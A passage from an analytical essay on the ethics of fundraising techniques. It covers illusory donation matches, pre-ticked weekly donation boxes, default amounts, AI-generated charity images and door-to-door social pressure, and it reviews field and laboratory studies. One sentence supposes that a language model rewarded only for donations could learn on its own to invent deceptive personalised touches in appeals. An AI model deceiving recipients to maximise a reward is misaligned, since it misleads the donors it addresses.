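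GiveWell's later position comes closest to defending matching while accepting the criticism of it. In 2020 GiveWell still suspected that many matching donors would have given regardless, but said it would run more matching campaigns itself. The announcement, quoted in Kaufman's *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), said that to make the matches real, GiveWell would ask people interested in extending its reach for an additional gift to fund the match, and look at their giving history to judge whether they would have given the money otherwise. Kaufman, whose wife was on GiveWell's board, replied that donors wouldn't realize how much weaker this vetting was than GiveWell's vetting of charities. It is hard to check what a donor would have done, especially when she has a reason to say she wouldn't have given the money otherwise.

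A charity that advertises an illusory match misleads readers if they come away thinking that their $50 will add $100 to the charity's funds when it will add only $50. How much their gift adds is the one thing the match was supposed to change. A less scrupulous charity could argue that the offer is literally true, because the large donor promised a dollar for every dollar and paid it, but Sunstein's airline could say much the same about its $199 ticket.

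The Munich letters help to show whether their gifts depend on that mistake. To correct an illusory match, a charity would have to tell people that the large donor is giving his money whatever they do. The second letter in the table did this, and it raised no less than the matches. Most donors apparently didn't need to believe that they controlled someone else's money. Huck and colleagues estimate from the whole pattern of responses that about a third of people care how much they give but not how anyone matches it. Karlan and List mention that some people could also dismiss a match offer as a marketing trick.

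Some donors probably depend on the mistake, though. The share who gave was somewhat higher under the two ordinary matches than under the announcement, a borderline significant difference. If the difference is real, a few people in every thousand gave because of the match and would not have given in response to the honest letter. An illusory match gets money from these people by deceiving them. The objection is more serious in a place like Kyrgyzstan, where the people most responsive to the price of giving also had the least to spare. So an illusory match fails the truth test, but only for a minority of its donors, and a charity with donors like Munich's would lose little by dropping it.

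### Deadlines and subject lines

Matching offers usually have a deadline. Karlan and List's reply card ended with "Let's not lose this match--please give today!" A deadline is genuine if something changes when it passes, such as the rains arriving before mosquito nets can be hung, or the matching donor keeping the rest of his money. The urgency is false if the charity would still count a gift toward the match a day late, or plans to announce another match next week.

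The matching experiments offer little evidence that deadlines work. More than 97% of donations to the opera arrived within its four-week deadline, but half the donors had given within a week, and people whose letter had no deadline were no slower to give. In the experiment by Karlan, List and Shafir, the match increased giving in the full sample only after the deadline had expired. Neither study isolates the effect of the deadline, because the same letters also offered a match, and a four-week deadline is much less immediate than one that expires the same day.

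Wikipedia's line about ending the fundraiser in an hour if everyone gave $3 was much more effective, but it is also harder to judge. The arithmetic may well be correct, yet everyone involved knows that most readers won't give. Some readers presumably took the line as a vivid way of saying that small gifts add up, while others may have thought the fundraiser was nearly over. Only the second group would have been misled, and we can't tell from the number of donations how large it was.

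Political campaigns ask for money in the same way as charities, and more often. For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 American elections, including federal and state candidates and political action committees. The researchers used a bot to sign up for the mailing lists, according to Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design. They then measured six tactics for getting people to open an email, three of which they classed as actively deceptive. One of these was formatting the "From:" line to make the message look like part of an existing conversation. In an earlier version of the study, with about 100,000 emails, a majority used at least one of the six tactics, according to GESIS's *New research project reveals manipulative practices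 in political emails*.

The study measured how often campaigns used these tactics, not how they affected donations. That matters for the truth test because anyone who opens an email with a false "From:" line finds out at once that it is a mass appeal, so if she then donates, she does so without the false belief. It would still be strange to call the deception harmless. Only about a fifth of political emails are opened, so a reader's attention is valuable to the sender, and the campaign got hers under false pretenses. We should ask whether she would have opened the email if she had known what it was, as well as whether she would have given.

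False personal touches like these used to require a template. A language model can invent a different one for each recipient, and it may learn to do this without being told to if its developers reward it only for donations.

### Pictures of people who don't exist

Most readers assume that a photograph in a charity appeal shows a real person. In October 2025, the Guardian reported in *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025) that AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty, children and survivors of sexual violence were flooding stock photo sites, and that leading health charities were increasingly using them in social media campaigns. The report gave consent and cost as the reasons. *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (PetaPixel, 2025) quotes Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp who has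 been collecting the images, as saying that they "replicate the visual grammar of poverty".

Concern about consent is a respectable reason for a charity to use AI-generated images. A real photograph of a survivor can expose her to people she is hiding from, and a starving child can't agree to become the face of a campaign. A charity that labels the image as AI-generated and explains why it used one deceives nobody. But Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* describes a University of East Anglia report that found charities and others had shared more than one in ten of the AI-generated images it examined without acknowledging how they were made.

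Arango and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with advertisements that showed children's faces made by a neural network. People who knew that a face was false or AI-generated were less willing to donate. They felt less empathy, and with it less guilt at the prospect of not giving. Baek, Kim and Kim, in *Effect of Disclosing AI-Generated Content on Prosocial Advertising Evaluation*, similarly found that telling people about AI-generated content made them think worse of a charity's advertisement. An unlabeled AI-generated image therefore seems to fail the truth test, since viewers believe something false and people who know the truth are less inclined to give.

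These experiments measured intentions, so the effect on actual donations could be smaller. A label also does more than correct a mistake about the child, because it tells people that the charity used AI, which some of them dislike for other reasons. An experiment on written appeals suggests that disclosing AI use can itself have a large effect. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave participants fundraising letters written by people or by AI. Both kinds increased donations, but the increase disappeared once participants learned that AI had been involved, even when a person had written the letter and AI had only edited it. In that case, the disclosure seems unlikely to have corrected any important falsehood about the cause.

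So a drop in giving after disclosure isn't enough to show that the original request misled anyone about something that matters. I think the case that it did is stronger for the pictures than for the letters, because the loss of empathy in Arango's experiments suggests that people had been responding to a particular child. It would be useful to compare a labeled AI image with a photograph labeled as posed by a model. If both reduced giving equally, the likely reason would be that neither showed a real child in need. If only the AI image reduced giving, the likely reason would be the use of AI.

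### Truthful appeals that still mislead or press

Labeling doesn't answer every objection to these images. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, points out that stock sites clearly mark them as AI, so the charities that buy them know what they are getting, and he finds the growing market more alarming for that reason. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026) notes that AI-generated charity pictures tend to rely on children, poverty and crisis, and urges charities to let the people they represent help write the prompts and approve the results. A donor who sees only pictures of starving children from a country may get a badly distorted idea of it, even if every picture is accurately labeled.

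Real photographs and true stories can also mislead. A charity that describes its most successful patient has told no lies, but readers may conclude that most patients do as well. The truth test covers this in principle, but it would be useless if it failed every appeal that leaves something out, since every appeal leaves out almost everything. A workable version would be to ask a sample of readers what they believe after reading the appeal about things that affect their decision, such as what $50 usually achieves, and compare their answers with the charity's records, though few charities have much incentive to do this.

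Requiring charities to tell the truth does not stop them from pressuring donors. The bell ringer who said "please give today" claimed nothing that could be false, yet many shoppers went out of their way to avoid her. With matching gifts, honesty can even add to the pressure. One of Kaufman's objections to GiveWell's verified matches is that they encourage large donors to extract gifts from other people by threatening to spend their own money badly. A woman who ignores a letter asking for $50 costs the charity $100 if the match is genuine, because the large donor has made his $50 depend on hers, but only $50 if the match is illusory.

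## Awareness: pre-ticked boxes, suggested amounts and disclosure

A donation form can state its terms accurately and still collect money from people who don't notice them. The awareness test is meant to identify requests that depend on people missing the terms. Most of the evidence concerns defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. The largest study of a default that donors may have missed comes from American politics.

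### A box that repeated the gift every week

In the summer of 2020, the donation pages of several Republican campaigns had a small pre-ticked box that made a supporter's gift repeat every month. During September and October, eight large campaigns changed the box to repeat the gift every week. A supporter who gave $50 on September 15 and overlooked the box would have paid $400 by election day.

*Dark Defaults* examined 14.8 million donations from 2.6 million people through WinRed, which processes donations to Republicans. Public records include donors' names and addresses, so the researchers could look for people who gave the same amount exactly seven days apart. Internet Archive copies of the donation pages showed roughly when each campaign changed its box.

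This study of political giving was not a randomized trial, because the campaigns chose whether and when to change the box. The researchers instead used a staggered comparison, in which eight campaigns switched at different times and another eight kept a monthly box throughout, ticked in some cases and not in others. If a presidential debate had made people more willing to give, donations should also have changed at campaigns that hadn't switched. The method could still mislead if campaigns tended to switch just as their own supporters were becoming more open to weekly giving. The researchers think the exact timing was unrelated to this, and their estimates held up when they accounted for each candidate's chances of winning.

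The share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before the change to 10.1% in the week after. The researchers estimate that the weekly box raised $43.5 million, about 11% of what the eight campaigns received after adding it. It also led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds of weekly gifts, while refunds of other gifts didn't change. The campaigns already used a pre-ticked monthly box, so these estimates measure only the effect of switching from monthly to weekly.

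Donation records can't show what anyone intended, but several patterns suggest that some donors signed up for weekly gifts by accident. If they had simply lost enthusiasm for their candidates, they should have wanted their other gifts back too, but they didn't. The weekly box also didn't lead donors to make smaller first gifts or give less outside the series, which we might expect if they knew they had agreed to pay several times. The box had more effect on people who had given less than $200 in that election cycle, and on people who had never started a weekly series before. Among people who had started one, the effect faded and was undetectable by the fourth week. They may have learned to look for the box, although someone who already gives every week also has less reason to sign up again. In a small laboratory pilot, about half of the people who bought something because of a similar box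 didn't notice that they had done so.

The low refund rate doesn't show how many donors signed up for weekly donations by mistake. Perhaps most saw the box and were happy to give weekly, and more than half of the weekly series did run until election day. But some mistakes probably went unnoticed. In *How political campaigns are raising millions through unwitting donors*, Ma and Woods interviewed a Florida businessman who missed the box and found out when his card company alerted him to about $20,000 in charges. WinRed refunded him quickly, but someone giving $10 a week might never have received an alert.

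The refund figure is also low because it reflects only the rise in the *share* of weekly money that campaigns refunded, so it omits the refunds that the extra gifts would have produced at the old rate. The main analysis also stops on election day, before donors could have seen all the charges on a statement. If half of the extra money came from people who had missed the box, as the pilot might suggest, mistakes would account for about $22 million, more than seven times the extra refunds. This is only an illustration, since people in a laboratory may be more or less careful than donors. We can be fairly confident that the box worked partly because people overlooked it, but we don't know whether that was the main reason.

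Testing a more visible version of the same default would help to answer the question. The digital rights group EFF describes a Democratic committee's page from August 2020 with a large section headed "Make it monthly!" The option "Yes, count me in!" was already selected, but "No, donate once" was in plain view. EFF thought that even this page required one-time donors to look carefully. If a campaign randomly showed donors either this layout or the small box, any extra repeat gifts from the small box would probably be due to its being hard to see.

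### Amounts already filled in

Donors are much less likely to overlook a preset amount than a pre-ticked box, because they came to the page to decide how much to give. *Defaults and Donations* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2014) varied the preset amount across 683,910 visits to donation pages on betterplace.org, Germany's largest donation website. The box for the gift contained zero, €10, €20 or €50, at random. Visitors could type in any other amount, and those who saw a zero had to do so to give.

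| Amount in the box | Donors who gave exactly this amount | Donors who gave this amount when the box contained zero | Visitors who gave | Raised per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | – | – | 3.35% | €1.69 |
| €10 | 22.5% | 16.1% | 3.39% | €1.70 |
| €20 | 22.7% | 12.5% | 3.35% | €1.68 |
| €50 | 18.5% | 12.0% | 3.23% | €1.77 |

Whatever amount the researchers filled in became the most common gift, but the total hardly changed, so a charity that looked only at its totals would have missed the effect. A preset €20 led some people to give more than the €5 or €10 they would have chosen, and others to give less than €25 or €50. When the preset was €50, fewer people would otherwise have given more than that, but slightly fewer visitors gave at all, which may have been chance.

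A research summary from the Institute for Public Relations reports that a default amount can make donations larger but fewer. The PayPal trial, which varied suggested amounts without preselecting one, found a similar trade-off between attracting donors and raising money.

The German page also asked donors to tip the website, which is itself a nonprofit. Here the default did affect the total. Altmann and colleagues preset the tip at 5%, 10% or 15% of the gift. Between 41% and 50% of donors removed the tip, but most of the others left it unchanged. About 30% of donors tipped 15% when that was the default, and practically nobody did otherwise. The 15% default brought in roughly 80% more in tips than the 5% default, without reducing donations to the charities. The page showed donors the full amount, including the tip, before they confirmed the payment, so showing people what they will pay doesn't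 remove the effect.

Donors may have paid less attention to the tip than to the gift. They may also have had little idea what a normal tip was and taken the default as a recommendation, which would be a sensible way to settle a minor question. In laboratory experiments by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025), people were more willing to accept a default when the interests of the person who set it were closer to their own, so they weren't following defaults blindly. But they were more likely to follow a default than advice containing just as much information. Some of a default's influence therefore seems to come from something other than the information it provides, which is a concern for the reasons test as well.

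A visitor who gives €20 on the German site knows what she is paying, though she may not realize that she would have typed a different number if the box had contained zero. A supporter who missed the weekly box didn't know she had agreed to pay every week. Her case is much more serious, and it also fails the truth test, because the page led her to believe she was giving once. She needed to know about the charges, and explaining the psychology of defaults would not have told her about them. It is less clear that anything has gone wrong for the visitor who gives €20. One way to investigate is to tell people that the default may be influencing them and see whether they still follow it.

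### Telling people about the default

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues did this in a laboratory experiment in which the default was to give €8 of a €10 sign-up fee toward cutting carbon emissions. Some participants read that the default might influence their decision, others read what it was for, and others read both. The default increased contributions, and none of the messages significantly changed its effect. (An earlier version of the paper described the results for the warning about influence as "somewhat inconclusive".)

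In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues found much the same for hypothetical medical directives, in which people record the treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The default still made a difference whether the researchers told people about it before they filled in the form or told them afterwards and let them revise their answers.

In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar offered 210 people at an American university free hot chocolate. Unless they asked otherwise, some got it with whipped cream and others without. Without a second sign explaining the default and its purpose, everyone took cream when it was included and 6% took it when it wasn't. With the sign, the figures were 90% and 2%. The cream was free, but the default effect also persisted among online workers who were choosing how many extra surveys to complete for two cents each.

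Steffel and colleagues argue that knowing about a default isn't enough to correct for it, because the default makes people think first of reasons to keep it and a warning doesn't show them how to think differently. Asking people to consider both options and explain which they preferred, as they might if they had to choose, did weaken the effect. If this is right, a charity that wants to know what donors would like to give should leave the amount box empty, because a notice next to a suggested amount won't undo its influence.

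In another of their experiments, people imagined renting an apartment. Telling them that the landlord had chosen the default to influence them reduced the number of luxury features they selected, whether or not these were the default, but had little effect on the number of environmental ones. Tenants apparently resisted what the landlord wanted when he stood to gain from it. Donors may be more forgiving, since most of a charity's money is supposed to help someone else. In a further experiment, people who heard about the landlord's technique before choosing rated his conduct 5.0 out of 7 for ethics, compared with 4.4 among those who heard afterwards, and were more willing to deal with him again. The timing did not affect what they chose.

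Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews the experiments on disclosure and finds that defaults almost always still work when people are told about them. Among the studies of defaults with real consequences, the only exception concerns charity. Gråd and colleagues gave participants a 50-cent bonus, with a donation as the default, and disclosure reduced the share who donated part of it from 62% to 50%. Disclosing a moral appeal or a statement about what other people do had no effect on giving.

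Michaelsen is cautious about these results, partly because people don't always take in what they are told. In several studies, only around half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had read. In another pair of studies, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and only about 60% did when a message pointed it out. Other people recognize a default without being told, so in some experiments the group that received no message may have known nearly as much as the group that did. Either problem could make it look as if disclosure doesn't weaken a default, even if awareness would.

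A disclosure can also become a request. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov and colleagues report that telling people the purpose of a default beforehand can increase compliance, and Michaelsen describes a related experiment in which the message seemed to influence people more than the default did. Most participants in this research are online workers who know that the researcher set the default and depend on researchers to approve their work. They may take a message about what the researcher hopes for as an instruction. Donors on a charity's website are under no such obligation, and they usually spend more than 50 cents of their own money.

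The experiments suggest that most people would probably not be outraged to learn about a preset amount. They provide little evidence about how donors would respond to a prominent notice about weekly charges, because that notice would change what donors thought they were agreeing to.

### When donors notice persuasion

If people dislike being persuaded, noticing the attempt might reduce giving even when nobody has hidden anything. Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012), in *Mixed reasons, missed givings*, tested fundraising emails on university alumni who had never donated. Some emails appealed to the donor's own satisfaction ("Alumni report that giving makes them feel good"), some to the benefit for students and staff, and some to both. Among alumni who opened an email, 6.5% gave when it contained one type of reason and 3.0% when it contained both. The size of the difference is uncertain because the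 8,000 emails sent produced 46 gifts.

The researchers think this happens because combining selfish and unselfish reasons makes an email look designed to persuade, which puts people on guard. In a second experiment, with 159 students, two reasons of the same type did no harm, so the number of reasons wasn't the problem. In a third, 88 students read an appeal for the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a charity for seriously ill children. Those who saw both types of reason were more aware of an attempt to influence them, felt a stronger urge to resist, and reported less intention to give.

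The link to awareness is weaker than the link to mixed reasons. Only the third experiment measured awareness, and it recorded intentions rather than donations. Its awareness questions also covered whether the message was "coercive" or had an ulterior motive. A student who agrees with those statements disapproves of the message as well as noticing that the charity would like her to give, so it is hardly surprising that she also wants to resist.

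If the explanation is nonetheless right, the email with one type of reason worked better partly because it didn't make alumni think about persuasion. Taken literally, the awareness test would count this against the email. That seems absurd, because the email was a plain request with a link to a donation page, and everyone who read it could see what the university wanted. The test makes more sense if it applies to a specific technique that a donor could easily miss, such as a ticked box or a preset tip, rather than to any attempt to persuade her. Otherwise a charity could fail the test because it writes well enough that readers think about the cause instead of the fundraiser.

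An experiment on awareness would need a neutral description of the technique and a comparison group that reads an equally unexpected notice about something harmless. Without that group, a fall in donations might only mean that the notice distracted people.

### If people know and give anyway

Suppose a charity pre-fills the donation box with €20, explains that this leads more people to give €20, and finds that the explanation doesn't change donations. The preset amount has passed the awareness test, provided that donors understood the explanation. Does passing the test make the preset legitimate?

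Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum objected to hidden influence because, they argued, we can correct for an influence we know about. The hot chocolate and apartment cases cast some doubt on this. A donor may know that the €20 is affecting her but be unable to tell what she would have given otherwise. Disclosure then gives her accurate information about the influence but little control over it.

She may also have read the explanation and decided that €20 is a reasonable amount. This is a much better reason for the effect to survive, but the number of donations will be the same in both cases. Comparing the results with those from an empty box only partly distinguishes them. On the German site, about ten more donors in every hundred gave exactly €20 when the researchers had filled in that amount than when the box was empty. These donors may have welcomed the suggestion or been unable to ignore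 it. A researcher could ask them to compare the two pages and choose a final amount, then count how many stayed at €20.

How much this matters depends on what is at stake. A donor can see the total and quickly change €20 to €10, and on average the German donors gave no more than they would have with a zero in the box. That doesn't seem seriously wrong, even if some of them couldn't fully correct for the influence of the suggested amount. The default tip is more suspect because it reliably moved money to the organization that set it. The pre-ticked weekly box is worse still, because people who missed it committed themselves to payments they hadn't considered. Andrey Simonov, one of the researchers who studied the box, told Columbia Business School that firms should bear more of the responsibility because they have to design a default only once, while checking every form takes people effort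 and attention.

Disclosure also does nothing to reduce pressure. EFF's advice to web designers includes an example of wording to avoid, in which a supporter is told that if she unticks a box, the organization will have to tell someone she is a "DEFECTOR". She will almost certainly notice the box, so if she leaves it ticked, it is probably because the warning has made it unpleasant to say no.

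## Freedom to refuse: social pressure and felt obligation

Few charities would call a supporter a "DEFECTOR" for unticking a box, but a volunteer's polite request at the door can also be hard to refuse, even if she says nothing false and hides nothing. Her visit fails the refusal test if people give mainly because saying no is difficult or awkward. To apply the test, we need to know how much people dislike refusing and how many donors would have refused if it had been easy.

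### What it costs to say no at the door

DellaVigna and colleagues designed their Chicago experiment to estimate how much people give because they want to and how much because they feel pressured. When solicitors arrived unannounced, about 41% of households opened the door. Counting those that didn't open it, about 7% of households gave when the solicitor was collecting for a local hospital, and 5% gave when the charity was out of state. A flyer announcing the visit in advance made people less likely to open the door but left the number of gifts about the same. The economists think some people who wanted to give made sure they were home, while a similar number who would have given reluctantly avoided the solicitor. Another version of the flyer made avoidance easier by adding a "do not disturb" box. Between 10% and 12% of households ticked it, and gifts fell.

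To put a price on this reluctance, the economists wrote down what a person gains and loses with a solicitor in front of her. If we leave out gifts by mail, which almost nobody made, her utility from giving *g* dollars is

*U*(*g*) = *u*(*W* − *g*) + *a* · *v*(*g*) − *s*(*g*)

The first term is the value to her of the money she has left from her wealth, *W*, after giving. The second is her satisfaction from giving, whether from concern for the children or from warm glow. The number *a* measures how much she cares about this charity, and *v*(*g*) rises more slowly with each extra dollar. The last term is the social pressure cost, the discomfort of giving nothing or too little while the solicitor is watching. It equals *S* × (10 − *g*) for gifts below $10 and zero for gifts of $10 or more. Her discomfort is therefore 10 × *S* if she refuses, and each dollar she gives, up to $10, reduces it by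 *S*. She feels none if she is out when the solicitor calls.

The researchers also sent people to other households with a survey, offering $0, $5 or $10 for five or ten minutes' work. This showed how much money it takes to change whether people come to the door, which helped the researchers put a dollar value on avoiding a solicitor. They estimate that refusing the hospital's solicitor was as unpleasant for people as losing $3.75, and refusing the other charity's was as unpleasant as losing $1.44.

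Suppose a woman cares about the hospital, but somewhat less than the average person who cares about it at all (*a* is 9.75, against an average of 12.8). Her first dollar would bring her about 92 cents' worth of satisfaction, so if she could refuse without discomfort, she would keep it. On the doorstep, the same dollar also removes 37.5 cents of discomfort, which makes it worth giving. She stops at $5, the point where satisfaction and relief together no longer exceed the dollar she gives up. With the researchers' estimates for the hospital, her options compare as follows:

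| | Satisfaction | Money given | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody calls | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| She refuses | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 | −$3.75 |
| She gives $5 | $3.77 | −$5.00 | −$1.88 | −$3.11 |
| She gives $10 | $6.48 | −$10.00 | $0 | −$3.52 |

Giving $5 leaves the donor 64 cents better off than refusing, but she would have been $3.11 better off if the solicitor had skipped her house. Someone who cared nothing for the hospital would refuse, because each dollar given would relieve only 37.5 cents' worth of social pressure. So in the model, even people who give only because of pressure care somewhat about the cause.

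The researchers estimate that about 75% of the hospital's donors, and 85% of the other charity's, would have given something even without social pressure. But only about half of each charity's donors were glad of the visit. The others who would have given anyway would happily give, for example, $2, but feel they have to give $5.

If "mainly" means that most donors would otherwise have given nothing, the visits pass the refusal test. That seems too lenient when half the donors would rather the solicitor hadn't come. The test also leaves out everyone who says no. In the hospital's case, about 34 of every 100 households opened the door and refused. Their losses, at $3.75 each, average about $1.28 per household visited, which is more than the researchers' estimated average loss of $1.10 across all households. On these figures, donors as a group gained slightly, and the people who refused bore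 the entire net loss.

For the other charity the estimated loss was 44 cents per household, which could be chance. The model also implies that offering a tick-box would cut the hospital's figure to 56 cents. (Whether the money raised could justify such losses is a separate question.)

These estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that pressure is the same for everyone and disappears at exactly $10. Under different assumptions about how concern for the charity varies between people, the cost of refusing the hospital ranged from $2.42 to $5.00, but the share of happy donors stayed just above half.

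The model also fits one of the main results poorly. It estimates that only about a third of households saw and remembered the flyer. If half the donors in that third had opted out, gifts would have fallen by about a sixth, but the measured falls were 28% and 40%. Both estimates are imprecise, so the gap may be due to chance. If it isn't, more of the donors were reluctant than the model implies.

### Avoiding pressure or avoiding temptation

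In the Chicago model, people avoid a solicitor because refusing her is uncomfortable. Andreoni and colleagues think that many of the shoppers in their supermarket study were instead avoiding empathy, which would have led them to give or to feel guilty for not giving.

When a Salvation Army bell ringer stood at only one door, speaking to shoppers and trying to make eye contact raised the number of donors by 55% and the amount given by 69%, despite the shoppers who avoided her. The researchers conclude that this direct appeal worked by arousing emotion, since it gave shoppers no new information about the charity.

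Their data give the comparison with cake only limited support. Somewhat more shoppers avoided the ringer at the first door when she was alone than when a colleague was covering the second, yet she received no fewer gifts. From this and similar comparisons, the researchers infer that most of those who avoided her would not have given if asked, and were avoiding having to say no. Only a minority, then, were like someone who stays away from cake because she would eat it if it were in front of her. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the empathy explanation directly, and that the Chicago model could also account for their results.

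Avoidance was much lower when the same researchers and several others repeated the experiment in Alaska. Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2015), in *Fair weather avoidance*, placed a young man at one of two doors of an Anchorage superstore to ask shoppers to buy a $1 button for a little-known kidney disease charity. On three ordinary November days, the share of shoppers using his door was 46.2% when he was there and 51.2% when he wasn't. After adjusting for the day and time, the team put avoidance at about 9%, compared with 33% in Boston. They suggest that the Boston figure was higher because that store had a convenient third door and the researchers there also counted people on their way out.

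On the fourth day the temperature was 0°F, and nobody seems to have avoided the solicitor. He worked for only one hour that day, so this is weak evidence. But if shoppers won't walk slightly farther in the cold to avoid being asked, they probably don't dread it very much. Trachtman and colleagues say their results provide no new evidence on why people avoid solicitors.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could remove the pressure and keep the appeal. The fundraiser would speak just as warmly, but then give every shopper an envelope to hand back sealed, with or without money inside, so that she couldn't tell who had refused. If people avoided her as much as before, fear of refusing in front of her would be an unlikely explanation. The researcher could also do the reverse, having the fundraiser ask in full view for money for something dull. (Letting people choose in private whether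 to watch an emotional video is another way to remove the audience.)

The answer affects how we should read the Chicago estimates. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that someone might dislike the idea of giving when she reads the flyer but enjoy it once she is talking to a solicitor. Their method would then measure her preferences when she read the flyer. Those are the right preferences to use if pressure changed her mind, but if the conversation made her care more about sick children, it is much less clear that her earlier wish to be left alone should count for more than her later wish to help.

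### Paying to leave quietly

In the laboratory, researchers can control who knows about a refusal. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked students to divide $10 with an anonymous stranger. After each student had decided, the researchers offered her $9 to leave instead. If she accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn there had been money to share. A student who cared only about how much each person got would have refused, since she could already keep all $10, or keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of 40 students took the $9, as did 9 of 21 in a repeat of the experiment.

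In another version, the stranger would receive any gift as an unexplained extra payment and would never know that someone had decided how much to give. Only 1 of 24 students paid to leave. The stranger would have gained just as much from the money as in the first version, so students who wanted to avoid their own generosity had the same reason to leave. Those who left the first version therefore seem to have been avoiding the stranger's expectations.

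Suppose a student thinks the stranger expects $5, and each dollar she falls short bothers her as much as losing 50 cents. Keeping the $10 is then worth $7.50 to her, and giving $5 leaves her with $5, so she would rather take $9 and leave quietly. The exit attracted students who had planned to give as well as those who hadn't. Of the 43 who had decided to share something with a stranger who would know about the game, 17 took the $9.

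This is fairly strong evidence that some people give only to meet expectations, even when they are anonymous and nobody can punish them. It doesn't rule out the empathy explanation for charities, because the strangers were other students with no special need, which left little reason to feel empathy.

People who would rather not take part seem to give little when they do. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found that paying people to enter a sharing game attracted mainly the least generous sharers. The gifts that disappeared in Chicago when people could tick a box to opt out were also small.

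Klinowski (2015), in *Reluctant donors and their reactions to social information*, adapted the quiet exit to measure how reluctant each person was. He had 308 students in Pittsburgh split $10 with a partner, then choose the chance, from 10% to 90%, that the split would be replaced by $9 for themselves and nothing for the partner. The partner would never learn which chance they had chosen. A student who was happy with her split should have chosen 10%, but 41% of students chose more, including 79% of those who had shared at least $2. Only 9% of all students shared at least $2 and then chose 10%. Some may have chosen a higher chance just because the experimenter offered them the option. Dana and colleagues used a private version of their game to check this, but Klinowski did not.

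### Gifts that arrive with the letter

A letter can also make refusing uncomfortable, even though nobody sees the reader throw it away. Many charities enclose address labels, pens or cards, which the reader can keep whether or not she gives. In December 2001, a children's charity sent 9,846 letters to addresses in and around Zurich, asking for money for schools for street children in Dhaka. In *Gift Exchange in the Field*, Falk (2007) reports that enclosing a small gift made donations 17% more frequent, and a large gift made them 75% more frequent.

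The small gift was one postcard of a child's painting with an envelope, and the large gift was four postcards with envelopes. In the earlier working paper, *Charitable Giving as a Gift Exchange* (Falk, 2004), 12% of people who received no gift donated, compared with 14% of those who received one card and 21% of those who received four. If donations above 500 Swiss francs are excluded, the charity raised 7.56 francs per letter without a gift and 12.21 francs per letter with four cards. People who had received cards gave slightly less in response to the next letter, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

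Falk thinks the cards made people feel they owed something in return. He considers whether a card might just have drawn attention to the letter, but doubts that four cards would attract much more attention than one. The additional donations also seem to have been somewhat smaller than usual, as we might expect from people giving out of obligation. But the four paintings may instead have made the children more vivid to readers. The letter also said that readers could keep the cards or pass them on, which should have weakened any sense of obligation.

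A charity that sends cards with its appeals could test whether they make people feel obliged to give by enclosing a prepaid envelope for returning them. If many people sent the cards back and the extra donations disappeared, the cards had probably been making people feel indebted.

When a charity adds a technique to an existing request, it makes more sense to apply the refusal test to the extra donors than to donors as a group. Of every 21 people who gave after receiving four cards, about 12 would have given without any. The charity would enclose the cards to win the other nine, and if Falk is right, most of those nine gave because of a debt they had never agreed to. The letter passes if we ask only whether donors as a group gave mainly out of obligation, but by that standard a charity with many loyal supporters could press everyone else as hard as it liked and still pass.

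In 2017 the economist Matthew Chao reported a direct-mail experiment in which offering people a thank-you gift for donating reduced the share who gave. People got the gift only if they donated, so nobody owed the charity anything for it. This fits the idea that the Zurich cards worked because people already had them, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### Small amounts and gradual requests

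In 1976, the psychologists Robert Cialdini and David Schroeder studied what happens when people are told that "even a penny" would help. As Klinowski explains, the phrase makes it harder for people to excuse themselves by saying that they can't afford to give or that a small gift would do no good. But most people who agree give more than a penny, because such a tiny gift would reflect badly on them.

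Klinowski's own experiment suggests that a similar message works best on people who give reluctantly. Before the game with the quiet exit, he invited his students to donate part of the $15 or so they had earned to a local volunteering charity. About 36% agreed when he told them nothing about other donors, compared with 58% when they first learned that an earlier participant had given 50 cents and 22% when they learned that someone had given $5. The 50-cent message didn't reduce the average gift, and it raised the charity's income per student to 98 cents, from 47 cents when students were told nothing. Among the students Klinowski classed as reluctant, those who were later most eager to take the quiet exit tended to respond most to both messages.

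"Even a penny will help" is an odd thing to call manipulative, because it is more or less true and gives people who had assumed that small gifts were useless a better reason to give. But it also takes away a polite excuse from people who don't want to give. We can't tell from the number of gifts which effect is larger. In Klinowski's experiment, the students answered at a computer and their donations were confidential, so if they felt pressure, it probably came less from an onlooker than from not wanting to think of themselves as stingy.

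Other students in the experiment learned about the $5 gift only after agreeing to donate, just before they entered an amount. They could still have entered zero, but none did. Klinowski estimates that about 40% of these donors would have declined if they had known about the gift from the start. The estimate is only suggestive because it rests on two small groups. Of the students who learned late, 30% donated, while 22% of those who learned early agreed to donate. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a charity can raise more by getting people to say yes before telling them what others give, as a salesman might hold back the full price until the customer has agreed to buy.

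Fundraisers can also start with a large request and then retreat to a smaller one. In a 1975 experiment, Cialdini's team asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counseling young offenders. After the students refused, the team asked if they would accompany young offenders on one trip to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request. In 2021, a team led by Oliver Genschow reported similar rates from a replication in Europe.

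Cialdini argues that people see the second request as a concession and feel they should make one in return. This is ordinary bargaining if the asker sincerely hoped for the larger favor, but if he made the first request only so that people would refuse it, he has conceded nothing. The second request then fails the truth test, because it depends on a false impression, and probably the refusal test too. Both experiments involved face-to-face requests for people's time. A donation page that suggests $500 and then $20 copies the sequence, but nobody is there to make a concession or be offended by a refusal.

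### How much pressure is there in ordinary asking?

The field experiments give four estimates of what it costs someone to refuse:

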